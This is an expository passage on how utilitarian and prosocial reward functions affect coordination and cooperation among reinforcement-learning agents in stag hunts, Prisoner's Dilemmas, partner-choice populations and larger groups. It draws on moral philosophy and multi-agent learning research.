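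The utilitarian and kindness agents would behave differently if either half of the dominance condition failed. If T is raised to 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian agent facing a cooperator should defect for a total of 7, while a kindness agent cooperates for a total of 6. If S is instead lowered to −1, a utilitarian agent facing a permanent defector should defect for a total of 4, while a kindness agent cooperates for a total of 3. Swapping the labels on the two actions would also distinguish them, because the utilitarian agent would relearn the game from its payoffs and the kindness agent would follow the label and end up in mutual defection.

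## A stag hunt in which utilitarian agents fail to coordinate

In all three games above, a utilitarian agent gets its highest reward by cooperating, whatever its partner does. That is no longer true in a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs. Two hunters each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. If both choose stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

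| Choices | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both stag | 4 and 4 | 8 |
| One stag, one hare | 0 and 3 | 3 |
| Both hare | 3 and 3 | 6 |

The total is 8 when both hunters go after stag and 6 when both go after hare. In either case, if one hunter switches alone, the total drops to 3. The sum reward therefore leaves two equilibria, stag-stag and hare-hare, the same two that selfish hunters have. Utilitarian hunters who both go after hare fall 2 short of the greatest total, and neither can raise their total alone.

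The sum reward does make stag the better choice at a lower probability that the other hunter joins in. Let p be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. A selfish hunter expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when p is above 3/4. A utilitarian hunter expects a total of 8p + 3(1 − p) from stag and 3p + 6(1 − p) from hare, so stag is better when p is above 3/8. The threshold falls because the utilitarian also counts the partner's gain from being joined, which is 4 if the partner hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare.

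A utilitarian hunter still does better to choose hare when p, the probability that the other hunts stag, is below 3/8. A hunter who has watched the other bring home hare nine days out of ten might put p at 0.1, which gives an expected total of 5.7 for hare and only 3.5 for stag. The utilitarian hunter is then right to choose hare, but doing so gives the other hunter one more reason to choose it too.

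### Acting rightly and missing the best outcome

Philosophers met this problem in debates over act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right when no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that people who all followed this view, and knew that they all did, would lose the benefits of promising and truth-telling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out the argument. Promises are valuable because people expect others to keep them. A perfect act utilitarian keeps a promise only when keeping it has the best consequences, which usually depends on whether the other person expects it to be kept. But the other person knows this, and has no reason to expect it unless the promiser already has a reason to keep the promise. If our hunters promise each other in the evening to hunt stag, each should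 do so in the morning only if the other will, which was already true before they promised.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, draws a more modest conclusion from a case that involves no promises. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push, and neither can influence the other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. This is the hunters' problem in different units, since subtracting 3 from each of the hunters' totals and doubling the result turns 8, 3 and 6 into 10, 0 and 6.

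If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each has acted rightly by act utilitarian standards, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0. Yet the pair has missed the best outcome. Regan also argues that everybody always acts rightly in the best outcome, so act utilitarianism never rules it out. In game terms, an outcome with the greatest total in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, but there may also be worse equilibria.

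Most people's first reaction is that Whiff and Poof should obviously push. Regan doesn't deny this, but argues that act utilitarianism isn't what makes it obvious. People react this way because they compare what the two agents could do together, whereas an act utilitarian judges each agent's act with the other's behaviour held fixed.

A better objection is that if Whiff knows nothing about Poof, he might treat both of Poof's choices as equally likely, which makes pushing worth 5 on average and not pushing 3. Regan answers with a variant in which Whiff pushing alone is worth 5, with everything else unchanged. Whiff still pushes (7.5 against 3), but Poof now does slightly better on average by not pushing (5.5 against 5), so the pair ends up with 5, less than if neither had pushed. This matters for learning agents because they often begin by acting at random, so each has a partner who is equally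 likely to make either choice. Unlike Whiff and Poof, who choose once, learning agents can choose again. After Whiff had settled on pushing, a Poof who could learn would find that pushing was worth 10 and not pushing 5, and could change.

The hunters might try to coordinate by making an agreement. In the debate over Hodgson's book, the philosopher Peter Singer suggested that a listener with no reason to think a statement true or false would give it an even chance of being true, and that trust could grow from there. An even chance would be enough for the hunters, since it is above 3/8. Regan objects that the listener might just ignore the statement, leaving p unchanged. On this account, an agreement helps if people already tend to keep agreements, and act utilitarianism alone does not ensure that they do.

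Other defenders of act utilitarianism appeal to precedent, since people who have coordinated before can expect to do so again. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* counters that Hodgson's dilemma would prevent the first precedent from forming. This objection seems too strong for learning agents, which try actions at random and can succeed in a stag hunt by chance, without any reason to expect success. But they can also hunt hare by chance, and doing so repeatedly would set a precedent for hunting hare.

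In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) argues that the mistake is to treat moral choice as a reaction to the world as the agent finds it. That world includes other people, whose actions depend partly on what they think they ought to do. The usual learning set-up makes the same assumption by treating the other agents as part of the environment.

### Following a rule or finding a partner

The economist John Harsanyi thought that utilitarians should judge rules instead of single acts. A rule utilitarian asks which rule would produce the greatest total if everyone followed it, and follows that rule. "Hunt stag" yields a total of 8 and "hunt hare" yields 6, so both hunters hunt stag without guessing each other's intentions.

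The hunters need only this coordination effect, which Harsanyi's *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977) separates from two others. The expectation effect comes from people being able to rely on a rule, and the incentive effect comes from what the rule encourages them to do. Harsanyi illustrated both with promises and thought they marked the basic difference between act and rule utilitarianism.

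*Consequentialism and voting* discusses a larger example of Harsanyi's, in which 1,000 voters all favour a measure that passes only if every one of them votes. Harsanyi held that rule utilitarians would vote and act utilitarians would stay at home. But as in the stag hunt, full turnout is also an equilibrium for act utilitarians, because one who expects the other 999 to vote should vote too if the measure is worth more than the trouble of voting. This equilibrium is fragile. If each of the others votes independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all 999 do so is about 1 in 23,000, which a rule utilitarian doesn't need to calculate.

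The rule fails when the other hunter is committed to hunting hare. Following "hunt stag" then produces a total of 3, when hunting hare would have produced 6. Regan shows that the natural repair, a rule to hunt stag if the other hunter does and hare otherwise, brings back the original problem, because two hunters who both hunt hare are following it perfectly. Later economists often apply the rule only to fellow rule utilitarians and take everyone else's behaviour as given. This handles the committed hare hunter if the other hunter can recognise one.

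Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, makes that recognition part of the theory. An agent should proceed as follows:

1. Be ready to join in producing the best outcome with anyone else who is willing.
2. Work out who those others are. They must understand the situation and must themselves correctly identify who is willing.
3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond.
4. Identify the best plan for the willing group, given that behaviour.
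5. Carry out one's own part of the plan.

Two hunters who complete these steps recognise each other, see that hunting stag together is their best plan, and get a total of 8. A hunter who correctly identifies the other as a committed hare hunter is a group of one and hunts hare, for a total of 6. Each total is the best available in its case. Regan calls a theory adaptable if, as here, its followers produce the best outcome they can as a group, however many of them there are.

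Co-operative utilitarianism solves the hunters' problem in theory, but it relies on the second step, in which each hunter identifies who else is willing to cooperate. Two willing hunters who each mistake the other for a hare hunter will both hunt hare. Regan counts this as a failure to follow the theory, not a flaw in it, but the hunters still miss the stag. If a hunter is unsure, and expects everyone except a cooperator to hunt hare, a utilitarian calculation favours stag only when the hunter is more than 3/8 confident that the other is a cooperator. The hunter is now uncertain about the other's character instead of the other's action. The definition of adaptability also leaves out any welfare lost in carrying out the procedure. If working out who is willing reduces the hunters' welfare by more than 2, they would have done better to hunt hare from the start.

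Regan also proves that a theory cannot be adaptable if it only grades acts, telling each agent to do "the act which" meets some test. To be adaptable, it must also give its followers a way of deciding together. There is a loose parallel in machine learning. Replacing each agent's payoff with the total changes how the agent grades its actions, but two equilibria remain, and which one the agents reach depends on how they learn.

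### Making one hunter prosocial

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, ask how much a designer can achieve by changing the reward of only one learner. Their prosocial agent learns from the weighted reward of the previous section, with a weight of α on its partner's payoff and 1 − α on its own, so an α of ½ makes it utilitarian. They write h for the payoff from hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the other hunts and m for foraging together, and define a generalised stag hunt by h > c ≥ m > g. An agent prefers to hunt when it believes that its partner will do so with a probability above

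p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

With our hunters' payoffs this is (3 − 3α)/4, which gives 3/4 for the selfish hunter and 3/8 for the utilitarian one.

To see how the threshold affects learning, Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine agents that choose the better action given their current belief, then adjust that belief towards what their partner just did. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt stag, become more confident in each other, and keep hunting stag. If both start below, they settle on hare in the same way. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how fast each adjusts. The starting beliefs that lead to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction. The basins are easy to work out for our hunters if the two starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

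| Pair of hunters | Sure to reach stag | Sure to reach hare | Depends on learning speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One utilitarian | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both utilitarian | 39% | 14% | 47% |

One utilitarian hunter halves the share of starting points that are sure to end in hare. The selfish hunter benefits too, because hunting stag is its better choice once its partner reliably does so. This is the main difference from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a selfish player does better by exploiting a reliable cooperator.

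Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove a stronger result for any generalised stag hunt. At α = (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is never worse than foraging, whatever the partner does. If either agent reaches that level, the pair is drawn to stag-stag from any starting beliefs short of complete certainty. The required α is 1/3 in the earlier Stag Hunt, which a utilitarian agent, with α = ½, exceeds. For our hunters it is 1, which only a hunter who gave no weight to their own payoff would reach. Utilitarian rewards therefore give our hunters a larger basin of attraction for stag-stag without guaranteeing that they reach it. Raising α above ½ makes an agent care more about its partner than itself, so it may accept a loss that lowers the total.

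Their first experiment used agents that learn by policy gradient, which directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The payoff was 2 for hunting together and always 1 for foraging, while the payoff for hunting alone varied. If that payoff were −2, the game would be our hunters' game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Selfish pairs did badly when the payoff for hunting alone was low enough. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but neither change ensured a good outcome.

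A single prosocial agent helps less in some larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, a prosocial agent at the centre made a large difference because it was every other agent's only neighbour. In a network where everyone played everyone, one prosocial agent had little effect. With our hunters' payoffs, a selfish agent in that network would do better by hunting stag only if all four neighbours did too, and a prosocial agent guarantees only one of the four.

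A group can also fail to coordinate when every member is prosocial. In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player's effort reduces its own reward, and everyone receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Five prosocial agents still coordinated poorly on full effort, even when the multiple was high. When the other four players choose at random, the chance that they all pick 5 is 1 in 1,296, so an agent that raises its effort from 4 to 5 almost always lowers both its own reward and the group's total.

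Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games with many steps, which neural networks learned from images of the board. In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents, so both gain if they wait. One prosocial agent helped here because agents moving at random often run into mature plants, and once one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait. In Markov Stag Hunt, a stag chases the nearest agent around a 5 × 5 grid. It gives 5 points to each agent if they step on it together and takes points from an agent that steps on it alone. One prosocial agent helped little in this game because, early in training, the chased agent usually met the stag without its partner, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. In another version the stag ran from the agents, and they never learned to hunt it, because they hardly ever reached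 it at the same moment by chance and so had little experience of the reward to learn from.

### Why learners settle for less

With only two actions, random exploration under the sum reward favours the better equilibrium, in which both agents hunt stag. Against a partner that picks stag half the time, stag gives an average total of (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 and hare gives (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The same holds in every symmetric two-action game in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, because the mismatched outcomes add the same amount to both averages. Utilitarian learners in such a game mostly get stuck when they explore too little or start with a habit of hunting hare.

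A third action can reverse this. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). One agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and both receive the number in the cell.

| | Column X | Column Y | Column Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row Y** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row Z** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

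The best outcome is 11, when both agents choose X. But against a partner that acts at random, the row agent averages about −6.3 from X, −5.7 from Y and 1.7 from Z, and the column agent averages about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both are therefore drawn to Z, which gives them 5. The row agent can then discover that Y gives 6 against Z, and after it switches, the column agent can discover that Y gives 7 against Y. They stop there, since an agent that tries X alone gets −30. If the partner plays X with probability p and Y otherwise, X is the row agent's best choice only when p is above 30/41, or about 73%. The column agent needs p to be above 36/47, or about 77%, because Z gives it 6 when the row agent plays Y. Our selfish hunter needs 75%, so the climbing game requires about as much confidence even though the agents' interests are identical.

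Although Z is part of no equilibrium, it is much of the reason the agents fail to coordinate on X. If they could choose only X or Y, random exploration would favour X, with an average of −9.5 against −11.5. Z is a safe choice for each agent while the other is still unpredictable, and by the time both are predictable, they have stopped trying X. Peysakhovich and Lerer make the general point that strategies that nobody ends up playing can still determine which equilibrium learners reach.

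A single controller that chose both actions could try all nine cells and keep the best. Garrido-Merchán warns against assuming that separate learners will do as well. Treating a common-payoff game as one decision problem gives the right value for the best outcome, but it doesn't explain how agents that choose separately will reach that outcome. Central control also needs far more computation as agents are added, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions.

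One family of methods keeps the learners separate but makes them optimistic. An ordinary learner averages its rewards, so it undervalues X when its partner's exploration leads to low rewards. Lenient learning ignores many of the low rewards early on, and Frequency Maximum Q-learning adds a bonus to an action's value based on its best reward and how often that reward occurs. In the climbing game, a row agent that remembered only the best result of each action would value X at 11, Y at 7 and Z at 5, and would choose X. A column agent would value Z at 6 and also choose X. However, such an agent can easily overvalue an action whose rewards vary by chance. If both agents choosing Z paid 14 or −4 with equal probability, the average would still be 5, but both would remember the 14 and choose Z.

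A more recent method, the Pareto Actor-Critic of Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht (2023), trains each agent on the assumption that the others will choose the actions that are best for it. In a common-payoff game, those actions are also best for everyone. Christianos and colleagues report that the method, which uses the actions of all the agents during training, reached the best equilibrium in a range of matrix games. Its assumption is close to Harsanyi's reply to the act utilitarian, which was to choose as though the others will do their part.

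This assumption works when the designer trains all the agents together. But if the hunter's partner only ever hunts hare, the assumption leads the hunter to hunt stag alone, for a total of 3, while a learner that averaged its rewards would have switched to hare, for a total of 6. Lenient learners reduce this risk by ignoring fewer low rewards as they gain experience, so a partner who keeps hunting hare eventually lowers their estimate of the value of hunting stag.

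## Sixteen agents that choose their partners

In the two-player experiments, the experimenters assigned each agent its partner. A utilitarian agent paired with a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma kept cooperating and losing as a result. If agents could choose their partners, a cooperator might avoid defectors without having to punish them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tested partner choice in populations of sixteen agents in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*.

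### Nine rewards and nine populations

The game is again the Prisoner's Dilemma, now with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total, so a utilitarian agent should cooperate with everyone.

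Five of the nine rewards come from the two-player experiment: selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness. The other four are antisocial opposites. The anti-utilitarian agent's reward is the negative of the sum of the two payoffs, and the malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its last game. The inequality agent's reward rises with the gap between the payoffs, and the aggressive agent gets 5 whenever it defects. Each of the nine populations has eight agents of one type and one agent of every other type.

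In each episode, each of the sixteen agents chooses a partner and plays one round with it, which makes sixteen games. An agent has two neural networks. One picks the partner based on the latest move of each of the other fifteen agents, and the other decides whether to cooperate based on the partner's latest move. Q-learning trains both on the agent's own type of reward. Throughout training, agents pick a random partner 10% of the time and a random move 5% of the time. Several agents may choose the same partner, and a chosen agent must play. Tennant and colleagues ran each population for 30,000 episodes and repeated this twenty times.

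### What a utilitarian majority achieved

The populations with a utilitarian or a kindness majority cooperated most, at about 70% by the end. With a utilitarian majority, cooperation stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes and settled after about 13,000. With a kindness majority, it was high early on, dropped to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered. The utilitarian agents learned to cooperate more slowly than the kindness agents, probably because a kindness agent's reward depends only on its own move. A utilitarian agent's reward changes by 2 with its own move and by another 2 with its partner's, so the effect of its own move is harder to detect.

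Much of the 70% cooperation could come from the agents' own rewards rather than from their influence on each other. Ten of the sixteen have rewards that favour cooperating: the eight utilitarian agents, the kindness agent and the deontological agent. If those ten always cooperated and the other six always defected, the cooperation rate would be 62.5%. The equality agent does best by matching its partner, and in this population it mostly meets cooperators. If it cooperated too, the rate would be 69%.

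The same count applies to the minimum reward, the lower of the two payoffs in each game, averaged over all games. Tennant and colleagues report values around 1.5 for the utilitarian and kindness majorities. The table compares the results with simple cases that leave out random moves.

| Case | Share of moves that are cooperative | Minimum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steady cooperators, random partners | 62.5% | 1.25 |
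| 11 steady cooperators, random partners | 69% | 1.46 |
| 10 steady cooperators, everyone chooses a cooperator | 81% | 1.88 |
| Utilitarian majority, as reported | about 70% | about 1.5 |

The reported figures are close to what eleven steady cooperators would produce with random partners, so the composition of the population is enough to explain most of the 70%, and probably nearly all of it. Partner choice may still have helped, because the totals do not include how often each of the other agents cooperated. A run with random partners would show whether it did.

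The selfish agent gives a better test of influence, since nothing in its own reward favours cooperation. Among mostly utilitarian agents, it at first cooperated more than in most other populations, but by the second half of training its cooperation had fallen to about 10%, including a few points from random moves. With a majority of equality agents, its cooperation stayed near 40%. Equality agents tend to match their partners, so a selfish agent may gain by cooperating with them, whereas utilitarian agents cooperate with it regardless of what it does.

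### Why choosing partners gave so little protection

Across the nine populations, prosocial agents generally collected less game payoff than selfish and antisocial ones, but this need not happen when agents can choose their partners. In the earlier example of ten steady cooperators and six steady defectors, a cooperator with random partners earns 3.6 per episode on average and a defector earns 6. If everyone chooses a cooperator, the cooperators earn 6 on average and the defectors only 4, because each defector plays just the one game it starts. Cooperators earn more than defectors once agents deliberately choose cooperators about 55% of the time and choose at random otherwise.

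So partner choice can work in this game, but only if enough agents want cooperative partners. Few types do, as the rewards in the next table show. The table gives the highest reward each type can get in a single game from a partner that cooperates and from one that defects.

| Type | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 |
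| Equality | 1 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −4 | −2 |
| Malicious deontological | 5 | 0 |
| Inequality | 1 | 1 |
| Aggressive | 5 | 5 |

Only the selfish, utilitarian and malicious deontological agents gain from finding a cooperator, and the selfish and malicious agents gain by exploiting it. A kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating with any partner, so it has no reason to choose carefully. The utilitarian agent does, a difference that the two-player games could not show. Yet populations with a utilitarian majority and those with a kindness majority ended at about the same level of cooperation, so this preference made little visible difference.

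The rule that a chosen agent must play also favours exploiters, because a utilitarian agent has to play every defector that picks it, however carefully it picks its own partner. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study refusal in a theoretical model where people choose between an AI delegate that can only cooperate and one that can also defect. With random matching and no right to refuse, selfish people exploit those who have committed themselves to cooperating, and willing cooperators become rarer over time. If people can refuse to play after seeing the other side's choice of delegate, there is an equilibrium in which everyone commits to cooperating and would refuse anyone who hadn't, but other equilibria still favour selfish people.

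However, a utilitarian agent might not use a right to refuse. If a refused game gives both players 0, turning a defector away lowers the total from 4 to 0, because the defector loses 4 and the agent gets 0 either way. Under the sum reward, refusal makes sense only if it leads the defector to behave better later or to spend its time on a more productive game. The same difficulty arose with punishment.

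### Deontological agents that look for defectors

The population with a deontological majority also had ten agents whose rewards favour cooperating, but cooperation levelled off at about 60%. The deontological agents themselves learned very early to cooperate almost all the time. They then chose anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents as partners, and those agents defected against them.

Their reward, a penalty of 5 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, explains this choice. An agent that intends to cooperate still makes a random move 5% of the time, and half of those moves are defections. It therefore expects to lose 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 per game with a partner that has just cooperated, and nothing with one that has just defected. Nothing else in the reward distinguishes one partner from another, so even this small difference can decide whom it picks.

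Deontological agents scored highly on their own reward by avoiding partners they could wrong, but they did badly on every other measure and had the lowest game payoff of any type. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well when paired with them. A utilitarian agent would choose cooperative partners over exploitative ones, because a cooperative partner brings a total payoff of 6 and an exploitative one brings 4. The sum reward has an advantage over a rule that only forbids something, because it gives the agent a reason to seek good outcomes as well as avoid bad acts.

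### Selfish agents that learn to retaliate

The disappointing results for partner choice are surprising because an earlier experiment had produced cooperation from selfish agents alone. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, used the same payoffs, the same exploration rates and the same rule that a chosen agent must play. With random partners, their agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the population went through four phases:

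1. At first, agents choose partners badly, and nearly all of them learn to defect.
2. From about episode 2,500, they have learned to find partners that recently cooperated, and they exploit them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents play tit for tat. Exploitation falls steeply, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation is the most common outcome.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games end in mutual cooperation and the population is fairly stable.

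Retaliation discourages defection. A defector looking for a victim sees only each agent's last move, so it can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat agent that has just cooperated. As tit for tat spreads, more of the defector's targets retaliate. But an agent that has just punished a defector attracts fewer partners, because its own last move was a defection. In the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most, benefiting from punishment by other agents.

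Utilitarian agents in the sixteen-agent populations cooperate unconditionally, and hardly any other agents punish defectors for them. When selfish agents were the largest group, they still mostly defected, even though there were eight of them and they had the same kind of partner choice as in the earlier experiment. The other eight agents had different rewards, and some of them always cooperated or always defected, however they were treated. Many agents also chose selfish partners about as often as any others, so selfish agents did not lose partners by defecting. To police itself, a population seems to need members that value their own payoff enough to respond to punishment.

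Even in the original setting, cooperation among selfish agents was sensitive to the exploration rate. When Anastassacos and colleagues raised the rate, the population moved through the phases faster but cooperated less. When they lowered it, the agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

Telling agents more about their opponents can also reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) let 32 selfish agents choose partners and, in some runs, told each agent which opponent it was playing. When agents saw only the opponent's last move, adding its identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of games, because defectors could now recognise the unconditional cooperators and avoid the agents that retaliated. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50% again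 and no longer differed significantly from the runs without identities.

### When staying with a partner pays

Simulations like these don't show how much the results depend on the particular settings. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove some conditions for selfish agents in a simpler model. Each agent cooperates with a fixed probability, which it adjusts by policy gradient after each episode. After each round, a rule determines whether the pair stays together or the agent draws a new partner at random, so agents don't learn whom to choose. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 correspond to b = 3 and c = 1.

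Under the rule called Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together only if both cooperated. Suppose an episode has two rounds, and let μ be the average probability of cooperating in the population. An agent that defects in the first round gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. If the agent cooperates instead, a first partner who cooperates with probability y stays with probability y, and otherwise the agent draws again. Its second partner then cooperates with probability y² + (1 − y)μ, averaged over all possible first partners. That average equals μ plus the variance of y. Cooperating in the first round is therefore worth b × variance in the second, and it costs c in each round to cooperate. Average cooperation rises when

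b × variance > 2c.

Variance matters because there's no point in keeping a partner if all partners are alike. It also matters under the reverse rule, where pairs stay together only if both defected. Under that rule, an agent that cooperates gets away from defectors. If pairs always stay together or always separate, the population converges to defection.

Probabilities between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, so the condition requires b > 8c. Russell and colleagues state the weaker requirement b > 4c, but their formula implies b > 8c. The game in the two partner-choice experiments has b = 3c, which meets neither bound for two rounds. Longer episodes relax the requirement because a good partnership lasts longer, so the two-round condition is sufficient for any greater number of rounds.

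Without random fluctuations, the model never reaches a population of pure cooperators, even when cooperation rises. With fluctuations, the proof covers only an initial rise in cooperation, and only if the learning rate is low enough. The simulations used b = 3, c = 0.1 and a starting variance of 0.05, so b × variance was 0.15 and fell short of 2c = 0.2. A cluster of cooperators formed anyway, next to a cluster of defectors. Chance differences in what agents experience can probably explain this, because they spread the population out. When every agent started with the same probability of ½, a high enough learning rate produced a cooperative cluster in the same way.

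Utilitarian agents need none of this to cooperate, but they can add variance in cooperation across the group. Ten steady cooperators and six steady defectors have a variance of 0.23, nearly the maximum. With b = 3 and c = 1, that variance is worth only 0.7 to a selfish agent over two rounds, less than the cost of cooperating, which is 2.

### Mixed and uniform populations

A population can also vary in how much weight its members put on others, without any choice of partners. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle whose tangent is the average payoff of the others divided by one's own. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything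 for itself, one with a target of 45° wants the others to get as much on average as it does, and one with a target of 90° wants everything to go to the others. The agent learns from its own payoff minus a penalty for missing its target:

R_i = r_i − w × |target angle − actual angle|

A target of 45° differs from the sum reward because the penalty depends only on how reward is divided between the agent and the others. An agent that gets 2 while the others average 2 hits its target exactly, and so does one that gets 10 while the others average 10.

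Each population had 30 agents, and random groups of five played together. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if the agents leave some on each patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The table shows the average total payoff of a group and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents receive the same positive payoff and 0 when one agent receives everything. In the mixed populations, targets had a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°.

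| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Uniform altruists more than doubled the total of the selfish population in HarvestPatch, but the payoff went to a small number of them. Most agents in these populations worked for the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples, even though they preferred others to have them. Because the total doesn't show how the payoff was distributed, McKee and colleagues also compared the payoff of the median agent. It averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 and 4.2 respectively in Cleanup.

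They conclude that diversity helps, but the comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The best mixed populations had a mean target of 75°, and no uniform population had that target. The agents may have done well because 75° is a good target, whether or not everyone shares it. Comparing mixed populations with different amounts of variation gives more direct evidence. In HarvestPatch, more variation went with a somewhat higher median payoff when the mean target was high (p = 0.03). In Cleanup, there was no significant effect of this kind (p = 0.30).

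A later version of the reward is closer to the utilitarian one. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, drop the penalty and use the angle θ to set the weights directly:

R_i = r_i × cos θ + (average payoff of the others) × sin θ

With two agents, 45° weights both payoffs equally, which is equivalent to the sum reward. With five, the sum is an agent's own payoff plus four times the average of the others' payoffs, so the utilitarian angle is the one whose tangent is 4, about 76°. At 45°, an agent in a group of five gives its own payoff as much weight as the other four payoffs combined.

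Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with a range of angles, then trained a selfish agent against them. In games resembling Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the selfish agent learned to adapt its behaviour to each partner, and it did better with unfamiliar partners in some tests. In the game based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned a single policy for all partners.

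## Large groups that share one reward

Most of the utilitarian agents so far faced one partner at a time, so their reward was the sum of two payoffs. In a larger group the sum has many terms, and each agent controls only a small part of it. The incentive is still right, because any action that raises the total raises the agent's own reward by the same amount. But the agent has to learn by trial and error which of its actions raise the total, while everyone else's payoffs also move it up and down. Working out which agent's action caused a change in reward, and when that action occurred, is called the credit assignment problem.

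### One agent's effect on a noisy total

Suppose each of n agents gets a payoff that varies at random from round to round with variance σ², independently of the others. One agent has two actions, and the better one raises the total by δ. The agent tries each action k times and compares the average rewards.

The expected difference is δ, however large the group is. The noise is not constant, because the variance of the total is nσ², which gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of √(2nσ²/k). For δ to stand out by two standard errors, the agent needs

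k = 8nσ²/δ²

trials of each action. With σ and δ both equal to 1, that is 8 trials for an agent on its own, 40 in a group of five, 128 in a group of sixteen and 800 in a group of a hundred. Rewarding agents with the average instead of the total doesn't help, since it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor.

The data needed therefore grows in proportion to n, and it grows faster when payoffs rise and fall together, as they often do, for instance when everyone eats from the same orchard. If every pair of payoffs has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.1 raises the requirement for a hundred agents from 800 trials to about 8,700. Delay raises it further. If an action takes 50 steps to show its effect, the agent has to detect that effect in a return that also contains 50 steps of everybody's payoffs.

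A selfish agent's reward contains only its own noise, so it can learn much faster, but it learns nothing about its effects on others. Learning algorithms can speed up the utilitarian agent's learning somewhat by estimating the expected reward in each situation and learning only from the difference between the actual reward and that estimate. This removes the noise that the agent can predict from what it observes, which may be little if it can't observe most of the group.

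### Lazy agents

A group can also fail because one member learns before the others. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe teams in which one agent learns a useful policy and a second then learns to do nothing, because its early attempts get in the first agent's way and lower the team's reward. They call the second one a lazy agent.

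They illustrate this with two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Say the stronger player scores from 30% of shots and the weaker from 10%. Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.2 goals on average, so the weaker player learns to pass. That is the right decision at their present skill, but a player who never shoots doesn't get better at it, and with practice the weaker player might have reached 40%.

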